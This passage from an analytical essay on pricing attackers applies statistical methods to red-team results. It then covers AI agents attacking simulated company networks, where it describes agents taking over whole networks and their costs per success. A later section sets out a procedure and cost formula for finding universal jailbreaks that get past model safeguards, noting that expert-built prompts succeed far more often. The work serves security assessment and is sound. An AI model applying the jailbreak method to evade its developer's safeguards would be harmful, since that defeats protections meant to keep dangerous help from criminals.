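Retries have a similar problem. A 0.4 chance of success at stage 3 could mean that each try has a 40 percent chance, or that 40 percent of such networks have a certain flaw and the analyst doesn't know whether this one does. If this network lacks the flaw, repeating the same attack will never work, and the $500,000 estimate for stage 3 doesn't apply. The attacker then needs a new idea, and the table doesn't include the cost of finding one.

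Adding up the stages can also count the same work more than once. CISA's team worked out one combination of techniques for moving between Windows computers, then used it against management servers, administrators' workstations, a database and equipment operators' computers. If separate teams had costed each of those steps, each estimate would have included the cost of developing a similar combination. Suppose $60,000 of each stage's cost in the example pays for the same servers and malware. Counting that money only once, as Derbyshire's framework does, cuts the total from $600,000 to $480,000.

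The opposite mistake is to price a granted foothold at zero. Suppose the AI developer lets the testers start at stage 2 and reports only what they spent from there. If a failed stage can be retried alone, the reported expected cost of success would be $667,000, roughly half the true figure. If every failure forces a fresh start, the reported figure would be $917,000 instead of $3.4 million. The error is larger in the second case because the attacker has to get back in after each failure, and so needs just over four footholds on average, at $600,000 each.

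Pricing the initial access at zero is right for some attackers, such as an employee who already has a login. The five-part requirement lists starting access as a separate term, so an assumed-breach estimate can be right for a requirement that grants the attacker that access. The same estimate is misleading if quoted for an outsider. For an outsider, the analyst has to price the foothold separately, for example from an earlier exercise or from what criminals charge for logins. It is harder to say what granted access can replace when the attacker is a state.

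All of these corrections still assume that the attacker goes through the stages in order. In another assessment, CISA (2024) attacked a US federal agency and got in through an unpatched web server. The team took over the whole group of computers around the server but couldn't get further, so the next stage looked extremely expensive from that route alone. According to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*, a simultaneous phishing attack took the team straight into the Windows network, where it found administrators' passwords and went on to take over the agency's most critical systems.

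Attackers can also bypass the stages at an AI developer. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data and less secure ways of logging in among the methods of bypassing a security system altogether. It also notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives users full access to the weights. If an intruder could get a copy of the weights from a researcher's poorly protected server for $150,000, the developer's work factor would be at most $150,000, even if all three stage estimates were exactly right.

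Exercises that start from an assumed breach are especially likely to miss such routes, because the defender tends to choose starting points along the path it already has in mind. The ECB tells testers not to treat their scenarios as a playbook and to look for other ways to the target when they get stuck. A developer that wants a cost for the whole system, not only the stages it has thought of, could set aside some of the testers' hours for finding unplanned routes to the weights.

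## How much red teams differ, and what a failed attack shows

Each estimate in the last two sections came from a single team. A different team might have found another way in, or none, so anyone who relies on an estimate needs to know how much teams vary.

Hardly anyone pays several full red teams to attack the same organisation, so most of the evidence concerns individuals. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 web developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known flaws. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so the length of a report is a poor guide to its quality.

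### Ten professionals on one network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic comparison in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. Ten professionals each spent up to ten hours attacking a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each started with a student's account and received a flat fee of $2,000.

The professionals found between 3 and 13 valid flaws each. Dividing the fee by the number of flaws gives $154 per flaw for the most productive testers and $667 for the least productive, on the same network and the same terms. The researchers also scored each flaw for severity and technical difficulty, and the testers' totals ranged from 25 to 111. Active time at the keyboard did not correlate with success. The top scorer had also studied the network from outside before the recorded work began, and an hourly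 log would not have included that work.

All ten testers did, however, find at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator access to some machine. Any of them could therefore have shown the university that a skilled person with a student's account could take over a machine within ten hours, but the list of flaws it received would have depended heavily on which tester it hired.

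AI agents' results varied too. ARTEMIS, a system the researchers built to coordinate several AI agents, found nine valid flaws with one set of models and six with another. GPT-5 scored 53 points inside ARTEMIS, 39 inside OpenAI's Codex and 19 inside CyAgent. The researchers ran each set-up only once, using 2025 models, so some of the difference may be luck.

The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, which made it easier than a real attack. The short time limit made it harder. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, and with more time the weaker testers might have caught up.

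The only direct comparison here of complete, separately hired penetration tests is much smaller and comes from the cheap end of the market. *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* describes hiring seven freelancers, for $20 to $400 each, to test a login form with two deliberate flaws. Either flaw let an attacker bypass the login, and finding them took some manual work. Five freelancers found neither, and some of them thought they had broken into the server when they had only logged in to a decoy. The $40 freelancer used one flaw to get past the login but misunderstood why it worked, and the $400 freelancer found only the other flaw.

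All seven had excellent customer reviews, but a customer who receives a clean report usually can't tell whether the system is sound or the tester missed something. Although the results are weak evidence about experienced red teams, they show that having had a penetration test means little without some measure of the tester's ability.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two testers' lists can give an estimate of what both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose team A finds 12 flaws at the hospital, team B finds 10, and six are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, and there are about 20. In general,

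N ≈ n₁n₂/m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found and m is the number they have in common. The two teams found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain.

With more testers, the useful numbers are f₁, the number of flaws that exactly one person found, and f₂, the number that exactly two people found. If most flaws have only one finder, many more probably have none. A common estimate of the number that nobody found is f₁²/(2f₂).

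The ten professionals found 49 different flaws in 69 valid reports. Most of them found the same two flaws, while one or two people found most of the others. Eight people found a way to control a Windows machine through an unprotected web page, and six found a flaw in a server's management page. If these are the two common flaws, they account for 14 reports. The other 47 flaws then share 55 reports, which means that at least 39 had a single finder and at most eight had exactly two. The estimate of undiscovered flaws is therefore at least

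39²/(2 × 8) ≈ 95,

or about 86 with a correction for having only ten testers. The ten professionals together would have found roughly a third of the flaws. This is a rough figure, since testers may divide the same problem into reports differently. Many of the missing flaws would also be minor, and an attacker needs only one good path.

The method assumes that each tester's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether other testers found it. But testers take similar courses, use similar tools and look in similar places. Suppose the hospital has ten obvious flaws, which any team finds 90 percent of the time, and 40 obscure ones, which any team finds 10 percent of the time. On average, two teams would find 13 flaws each, with 8.5 in common. The formula gives 13 × 13/8.5, or about 20 flaws in all, when the hospital has 50. Both teams found mostly obvious flaws, so their lists overlap heavily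 and the formula greatly underestimates how many flaws they missed.

On the university network, the professionals missed a vulnerable old server because they all relied on browsers. The server had the same flaw as the management page that six people had found, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to load the page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in with a command-line tool set to ignore the security certificate. Another ten people who relied on browsers might have missed the server too. ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces, however, and missed the Windows machine that eight people had found.

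The estimate can also be too high. If the hospital asks one team to test its website and another to test its email, the lists won't overlap, and the formula will give an enormous number of flaws even if there are only a few. Teams should therefore have the same scope and work without seeing each other's results.

### An attack that stops before it succeeds

Suppose the hospital hires five red teams and lets each spend up to $100,000. Three reach the patient records after spending $40,000, $65,000 and $90,000. The other two run out of money. Their failures are called *censored results* because each shows only that success would have cost that team more than $100,000.

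The average attack cost depends heavily on what the analyst does with the two failures.

| Treatment of the failures | Average cost of success |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | $65,000 |
| Count each as $100,000 | $79,000 |
| Assume a constant chance of success per dollar | $132,000 |

Leaving out the two teams that failed is the worst choice, because they had the most trouble. Counting each failure as $100,000 also gives too low an estimate, since both teams would have needed more. The last figure divides the $395,000 that all five teams spent by the three successes. It uses all the data, but it assumes a constant hazard rate, which Littlewood and colleagues doubted.

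The median is safer because three of the five teams succeeded for $90,000 or less, so it is $90,000 whether the other two would have needed $110,000 or $10 million. With only five teams, the results also give a rough estimate of the success curve up to $100,000, but no direct evidence about the curve beyond that point.

The log should also record why a team stopped. The usual methods for censored data assume that the reason is unrelated to how close the attack was to succeeding. Running out of money on a date fixed in advance roughly fits this assumption. But if the hospital halts a test because the team has reached a server that controls patient monitors and continuing might cause harm, the log shows a failure at $60,000, though the team may have been a few hours from reaching the records. If a team instead stops because it has run out of ideas, another $40,000 might have bought very little.

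### How far a failure lowers the probability

Most organisations have one team and one result. If that team fails, the hospital wants to know how likely it is that a path to the records exists within the budget. The answer depends on two other probabilities: π, the probability of a path before the test, and d, the chance that the team finds a path if there is one. Bayes' rule gives

P(path exists, given failure) = π(1 − d)/(1 − πd).

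Suppose π is 50 percent and d is 60 percent. Out of 100 such hospitals, 50 have a path, and the team finds it at 30 of them. It fails at the other 20 and at the 50 hospitals with no path. So 20 of its 70 failures, or about 29 percent, are at hospitals an attacker could break into. If the team finds 90 percent of paths, it misses five, and the figure falls to 5 in 55, or about 9 percent.

The table shows the probability that a path exists after a failure, for different starting points.

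| Probability before the test | Team finds 30% of paths | Team finds 60% | Team finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 29% |

A weak team's failure is very little evidence that a hospital could withstand attackers with this budget. If such attackers usually breach similar hospitals, even a strong team's failure leaves considerable doubt. An analyst could estimate π from earlier exercises at similar organisations, though organisations that commission red teams may not be typical.

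Even if a path exists, an attacker still has to find it. Suppose an attacker is as good as the 60 percent team but searches independently. After that team fails, the attacker's chance of success is 0.29 × 0.6, or 17 percent. For the 90 percent team and an equally good attacker, it is 8 percent. The hospital required at most 5 percent, so neither team's failure shows that the hospital meets its requirement.

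The evidence also becomes less reliable as administrators install software and change settings. If a hospital without a path has a 2 percent chance each month of acquiring one, and nobody closes any paths, after a year the 29 percent rises to 44 percent and the 9 percent to 29 percent.

### Twenty-nine failures in a row

The 50 and 60 percent in the Bayesian calculation may be little more than guesses. The hospital can avoid using them by repeating the attack and counting failures. If each attack has probability p of success and the attacks are independent, the chance that n in a row all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that p is at most 10 percent, the hospital needs a run of failures long enough that it would happen no more than 5 percent of the time if p were 10 percent. Since 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, the hospital needs 29 failures in a row.

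| Claim about the chance of success | Consecutive failures needed |
|---|---|
| At most 50% | 5 |
| At most 10% | 29 |
| At most 5% | 59 |
| At most 1% | 299 |

After one failed attack, the hospital can claim at this confidence only that the chance of an attack succeeding is no higher than 95 percent. If one team in the series gets in, the hospital needs 46 attacks instead of 29 to support the 10 percent claim.

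At $200,000 each, 29 engagements would cost $5.8 million. If each lasted six months and they ran one after another, they would take over 14 years, by which time the hospital would have changed a lot. If they ran at the same time, the teams would set off alarms and interfere with each other. Sending one team 29 times wouldn't help much, because it would repeat its own mistakes. Attacks on 29 different hospitals would measure their average, and this hospital could be much worse.

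Large samples are more practical when each attack is short and the target is a copy of the real system. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues) describes a study in which 138 professional penetration testers took part in a full-day exercise on a test network. AI agents can repeat an attack far more cheaply than people can, and *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) suggests 100 trials per assessment. But neither a one-day exercise nor 100 short runs shows what three people could do in six months.

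### Making a failure informative

The hospital probably can't afford 59 red teams, so it has to get more evidence from each one. In the Bayesian calculation, that means raising d and measuring it.

Giving the team full access to source code, network diagrams and an employee's login, as in an assumed breach, should raise d. Lin and colleagues tried something similar with ARTEMIS, giving it hints, from detailed to very slight, about four flaws that professionals had found and it had missed. It found each flaw at least once. They concluded that its main difficulty was recognising where a flaw might be, and that it could usually carry out the attack after that.

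A failed attack is also evidence about more attackers when the red team had full access. If a team with the source code can't reach the records, an equally skilled outsider with the same budget and no source code would probably do no better. A failure by a team without the source code is much weaker evidence about an attacker who has stolen it.

The hospital can measure d by planting flaws. Suppose it adds ten to a copy of its network, without telling the team how many there are or where, and the team finds six. That suggests a detection rate of 60 percent, but with only ten flaws, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 26 to 88 percent. With a 50 percent prior, the probability that a path exists after a failed attack could be from 11 to 42 percent. If the team found 24 of 40 planted flaws, the range would narrow to between 20 and 36 percent.

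The seven freelancers together had 14 chances to find a planted flaw and succeeded twice, a detection rate of about 14 percent. A clean report from a tester with that rate would lower the probability of a path from 50 percent to only 46 percent.

Planted flaws work only if they are about as hard to find as real ones. People tend to plant flaws they would know how to look for, and a red team with the same training will find those more often than unusual ones. A good set would include flaws that caused past breaches and some paths that combine several small mistakes. Finding a single flaw is also easier than completing a path from the internet to the records, so at least some planted paths should be that long. A planted flaw on a live network gives anyone else who finds it a way in, so the hospital should use a copy of the network or watch the flaw closely and remove it afterwards.

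A company could also measure the testers' skill beforehand. XBOW, which sells an automated penetration tester, created 104 new tasks, so that nobody could look up the answers, and gave five professionals of different seniority 40 hours to solve as many as they could. However, someone working on such a task knows that it has a solution, while a red team at the hospital has to decide when to give up on a path that may not exist.

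Hiring several teams helps most if they think differently. Suppose each team finds 60 percent of attack paths, the teams' searches are independent, and the initial probability that a path exists is 50 percent. That probability falls to 29 percent after one team fails, 14 percent after two fail and 6 percent after three fail. An attacker as good as one of these teams would then have about a 4 percent chance of success, which meets the hospital's requirement.

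Now suppose none of the teams would ever try 20 percent of the possible paths, and each team finds 75 percent of the rest. Each still finds 60 percent overall, so a single team's record looks the same as before. But after three failures, the probability that a path exists is now 17.5 percent instead of 6 percent, and even after a hundred failures it would be nearly 17 percent. An attacker who shares the teams' blind spot would miss those paths too, but one with different habits might find them. For a third test, the hospital may therefore learn more from a specialist in old equipment than from another firm with the same methods as the first two.

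Teams also need a reason to keep trying. The professionals at the university received $2,000 whether they found three flaws or 13. Suppose a red team has used up its best ideas and thinks another week, which would cost it $15,000, has a 10 percent chance of success. With a flat fee, it has little financial reason to continue. A $200,000 bonus for reaching the records would make the week worth $20,000 on average, which is more than it costs. A $50,000 bonus would make it worth only $5,000.

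An unclaimed bonus is better evidence than an unclaimed bug bounty, because the hospital knows who tried and for how long. But a bonus also rewards a team for breaking the rules or taking risks with a live system, so somebody has to supervise the team. If the person who pays the team is a security manager whose job depends on a clean result, that manager may choose a gentle team, exclude the weakest servers or warn the staff. A failed attack would then be almost worthless as evidence.

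### Whether a test can show that a system is secure

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that an observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Years without a breach are consistent both with a secure system and with one whose flaw nobody has used yet. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the claim that somebody will guess it, because the claim has no time limit.

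So nobody can disprove a statement such as "you are not secure unless you change your password regularly". Disproving it would take an example of someone who is secure without doing so, and no observation can establish that a person is secure. A single successful attack, however, disproves the claim that some set of measures is enough.

Herley's main concern is that the list of recommended defences only grows as a result, because each new attack is a reason to add a defence and no evidence can ever justify removing one. He cites a calculation that someone who follows the advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of π.

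Claims that a measure merely improves security have the same problem. If people who use it suffer as many breaches as people who don't, its supporters can say that it helps only when another defence fails, that attackers chose an easier route, or that the attack is too rare to show up. For an attack that hits one user in a million each year, a fair comparison would probably require watching millions of people for several years.

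Herley's solution is to state a time limit or the exact conditions under which the measure should make a difference. He warns that a condition like "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too elastic, because anyone can say after a failed attack that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. The "high motivation" in IEC 62443's SL 4 has this weakness. A requirement that fixes the attacker's budget, time, skill level and starting access avoids most or all of it. If three experienced intruders with $200,000 reach the hospital's records within six months, the hospital can't say they were the wrong kind of attacker.

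Herley's asymmetry remains, but bounded claims let us quantify it. If the hospital meets its 5 percent requirement, a single attack has at most a 5 percent chance of success, so a success on the first attempt is strong evidence that the hospital doesn't meet the requirement. It takes 59 failures in a row to provide equally strong evidence that it does, and those failures cover only the plans the teams tried.

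Bounded tests can also give defenders a reason to drop a measure. If the hospital's staff complain about having to change their passwords every month, the hospital could build two copies of its network, one with the rule and one without, and pay matched teams to attack both. It wouldn't have to wait for a rare real attack, and it could choose conditions under which stolen passwords ought to matter. If the teams did equally well against both copies, that would count against the rule for this kind of attacker. With only ten teams on each copy, though, chance could easily hide a moderate benefit, so the hospital would want a larger experiment before dropping a rule that protected anything important.

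## AI agents as priced, repeatable attackers

At $200,000 a team, the hospital would pay $4 million for twenty red teams, ten to attack each of two copies of its network. It could make the same comparison with AI agents for a few thousand dollars. An agent is a language model that can run programs and choose its own next step. Testers can start the same agent from the same point as often as they like, and it keeps no memory of earlier runs. They also know what each run costs, because model developers charge by the *token*, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes.

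An agent's logs can also supply a curve of success rate against budget, which red teams almost never provide. A run that reaches its target after 40 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 30 million and a success at 50 million, so one set of long runs gives a success rate for every smaller budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recommend publishing this whole curve instead of a score at one budget. The curve shows what attackers could do at different levels of funding, from those with little money to the well-funded.

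### Two simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on *ranges*, simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and would take a human about 20 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $2,000 of labour. The agent starts with access to the network, so this is an assumed-breach test.

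Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and the best models were still making progress at that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who had stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results in May for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July a joint assessment by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), placed the Chinese model Kimi K3 well below the leading models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes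 simulated network attack* reports that it still completed the attack in one of ten runs.

In December the institute published results for a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no planted route to the target. The table gives the number of completed attacks, with a 95 percent confidence interval for each model's true success rate.

| Month (2026) | Model | Range | Successes | 95% interval |
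|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

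Ten runs are too few to rank models that perform similarly. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and finished nine of 20 runs between them, the newer one would by chance have at least six of the nine about 18 percent of the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence that the newer version improved. It finished that range in three of ten runs, while the first version never finished it.

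### From a set of runs to a cost per success

The *cost per success* is total spending divided by the number of successes, as with the hospital's five red teams. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168. All 12 runs succeeded, so if each had cost that much, the cost per success would also be $168. But a model that succeeds only 74 percent of the time could also succeed 12 times in a row. If its failed runs cost as much as its successful ones, its cost per success would be $168 / 0.74, or about $228. The interval for the cost per success is therefore $168 to $228.

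That interval covers only the uncertainty about the success rate. The cost of individual runs also varied, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A few very long runs could make the average cost much higher than the median.

The interval around the cost per success gets much wider when some runs fail. Mythos Preview's runs have no published price, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, three successes in ten runs would cost $283 each, with an interval from $130 to about $1,270. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to $213 to $400. Those 100 runs would cost $8,500, far less than a single human red team.

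The cost per success also depends on when the tester stops each run. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. The table fills in the other budgets, assuming every run uses all its tokens.

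| Budget per run (tokens) | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3% | 54 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 4 million | 10% | 39 million |
| 8 million | 16% | 51 million |
| 16 million | 21% | 76 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

Very short runs rarely succeed, and very long ones waste tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker with many similar targets would do best here with runs of about 4 million tokens. But these success rates are averages over many tasks, and about 8 percent of the institute's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. A hundred short runs against The Last Ones would probably all fail to finish it. A defender protecting one network should therefore test with long runs, even if each success costs more.

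### What the price leaves out

The $168 price doesn't show that a criminal could do the same to a real company for that amount. On Zero Energy, the models had their safeguards switched off, and a mistake in the network's setup put them further inside than the institute intended. They had no login, but Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the researchers as calling this a position of "assumed compromise". The price excludes the cost of reaching that position, as well as anonymous accounts and servers, the operator's time, and the five months the institute spent building the range.

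The biggest omission is the defenders. The Last Ones had none, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but nobody to investigate alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so a security team that cut off access after six hours would have stopped it less than halfway through.

There is some evidence that avoiding detection is also where agents have improved least. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On separate tests of evading defences, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent. GPT-6 Astra also had no success against fully hardened targets. Similarly, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports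 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the Zero Energy result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

The price can also overstate an attacker's cost. The institute gave the agents no human help and expects that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. Token prices also depend on what each developer chooses to charge. A 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model, costs $1.19 at its developer's advertised price, about a seventieth of the price for Opus 4.6.

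An agent's skill also doesn't match that of any particular adversary. It may know more about obscure protocols than any criminal group and still get stuck on something a human tester finds easy, as ARTEMIS did with graphical interfaces. Running it 59 times is like sending the same red team 59 times. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy. Someone who tested the network only with that model could have kept adding failed runs and concluded that the network was secure, yet the model's successors got in on every run they finished.

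### The price of getting past a model's safeguards

A criminal who wants to use one of these models must first get past its safeguards. A *jailbreak* is a way of presenting a request so that a model gives help its developer meant to block. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate what it costs to find a reusable jailbreak. They tested models in June and July 2026 with requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They count a jailbreak as *universal* if it works on at least 75 percent of the requests in an area.

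Their attacker already has a list of candidate jailbreaks and goes through it in random order. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four work. Survivors go through a longer test of 103 requests in all, and the attacker stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (n / W) × r,

where

- c is the average price of one request
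- s is the average chance that a candidate passes the first test
- n is the number of candidates on the list
- W is the expected number that would pass both tests
- r is a correction, at least 1, for successful candidates that are near-copies of each other.

Suppose a request costs two cents and 10 percent of candidates pass the first test. The attacker uses 17.5 requests per candidate on average, which costs $0.35. If one candidate in 200 passes both tests, finding one that does costs $70 on average. Near-copies in the list of candidates leave the attacker fewer separate chances of success, so a redundancy correction of 1.5 raises the cost to $105.

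| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

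The leaderboard's headline figures are $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They are ordinary costs per success.

The dollar figures depend heavily on how the attacker works. Without the first test, the median cost across the five areas rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking is much more stable. In every variation of the first test that Timm and colleagues tried, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost between 2.3 and 3.6 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, and the other two models still cost far more than either.

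Skill matters even more than method. Of 1,000 randomly assembled candidates, 63 were universal in at least one area against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of another 500 put together by one experienced red-teamer, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, an attacker with that person's judgement would need about two candidates on average instead of 56. The requests would cost very little, and nearly all the expense would be the expert's time.

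"Over $14,200" is a censored result. Like the hospital's 29 failures in a row, 1,000 failed candidates only put an upper limit on the success rate, here about 0.3 percent. That sets a lower limit on the *average* cost of finding a jailbreak, but an attacker who spent a tenth of the average would still have about a 10 percent chance of finding one. The published formula should also give each model a different bound, since their prices differ, and a much lower bound when the first test is shorter. Yet the bound is the same in every censored cell and barely changes when the first test shrinks from 30 requests to one. I'd treat it as a rough lower bound for both models, not as a measurement of either.

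The study also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which tend to work better against strong safeguards but cost more. It assumed the attacker already has the researchers' software. Timm and colleagues therefore say that, for anyone without it, the figures are useful for comparing models but not as absolute prices.

### Why attacker-cost figures expire

AISI had expected Zero Energy to withstand every model released in 2026, according to Engadget. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold increase per year. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, or a 5.9-fold increase per year. AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since done better than either trend predicted.

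Task length here means how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time with at most 2.5 million tokens. The estimates are uncertain, partly because only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more. They also depend on the token limit. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens per task.

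The length of the tasks a model can complete can change separately from the cost of running it. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that the best models could complete from about two hours to 14. The models were the same, but each attempt could use 20 times as many tokens. Cost can also fall with little or no gain in task length. DeepSeek V4-Pro performs about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On tasks that both always solved, AISI puts the cost at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek's model, a drop of 98 percent.

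No one has measured how fast the cost of attacking a whole organisation is falling, so a defender has to assume a rate. If the cost of a given attack halves every h months, then after t months it is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h),

where C₀ is the cost today. The table applies this to the hospital's $200,000 requirement. The last two rows borrow the institute's doubling times for task length, purely as examples of fast rates.

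| Cost halves every | An attack that costs $200,000 today costs, in a year | Budget to test against today so that $200,000 still holds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | $141,000 | $283,000 |
| 12 months | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| 8 months | $71,000 | $566,000 |
| 4.7 months | $34,000 | $1.17 million |

A defender using a cipher can offset cheaper computing by adding a bit to the key every 18 months. The hospital has no equivalent, so it has to test against a larger attacker budget than its security requirement specifies, test more often, or improve its defences each year.

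The table assumes that AI makes every part of an attack cheaper at the same rate, but a bribe or a trip to the hospital costs about the same whichever model the attacker uses. If $50,000 of the $200,000 pays for such things and the cost of the rest halves every eight months, the attack costs about $103,000 after a year instead of $71,000. The cost of an attack that depends mostly on people inside the building will therefore fall much more slowly than the cost of one that depends on finding flaws in software.

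Better defenses can also raise attackers' costs. The time testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But this protection applies only to models that stay on the developer's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and remove its safeguards, and AISI found that such models trailed the leading closed ones on cyber tasks by only four to seven months.

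A figure for attacker cost should therefore come with the date of the test, the model and the token budget. If the hospital keeps a copy of its network for testing, it can run each important new model against that copy. At around $168 a run, 20 runs would cost about $3,400, so the hospital could afford to repeat the test several times a year.

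## Extrapolating from a red team's budget to a state's

The hospital can test itself against a $200,000 attacker because it can give a red team $200,000. An AI developer that wants to keep a foreign state from stealing its model weights can't give a red team a state's budget. The strongest class of attacker that RAND defines, OC5, has up to $1 billion for a single operation. A commercial exercise is more likely to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, cites pay of $200,000 to $250,000 a year or more for people who can find hidden flaws in software. At those salaries, a red team of four would earn $400,000 to $500,000 in six months.

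Suppose the developer pays for a $500,000 exercise and the team fails to reach the weights. The state's budget is 2,000 times larger, so the developer has to decide whether the team's failure is any evidence that a state would also fail.

RAND says that even the most advanced states rarely run operations on that scale. It cites allegations that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on all its cyber operations. By comparison, the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020.

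### What a state has already paid for

A state that spent only $500,000 on the operation would still be a stronger attacker than the red team, because it already has tools and access that the team lacks. This is why RAND objects to statements such as "a Chrome exploit costs $500,000 to buy or develop". States routinely build, maintain and reuse such capabilities, so the marginal cost of one more attack is much lower than the full cost including development.

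Suppose a state spends $50 million secretly modifying a network component that hundreds of companies buy. Using the modification against any one company then costs $200,000, mostly in operators' pay. Each use also carries a 2 percent chance of discovery, after which the state would have to spend another $50 million on a replacement.

| What the figure covers | Cost of one operation |
|---|---|
| Developing the component and using it once | $50.2 million |
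| The operators' work only | $200,000 |
| The operators' work and the risk of losing the component | $1.2 million |

The component lasts for 50 operations on average, so the long-run cost per operation is also $1.2 million. If every cheaper route were closed, the developer could truthfully say that an attacker starting from nothing would need $50 million, yet still lose its weights to a state operation costing $1.2 million. A requirement aimed at states therefore has to list what the attacker already owns, separately from the budget B.

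The $200,000 may also be too low if the state has more targets than its operators can attack, since each operation then means giving up another. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, too few to attack every company that might interest them.

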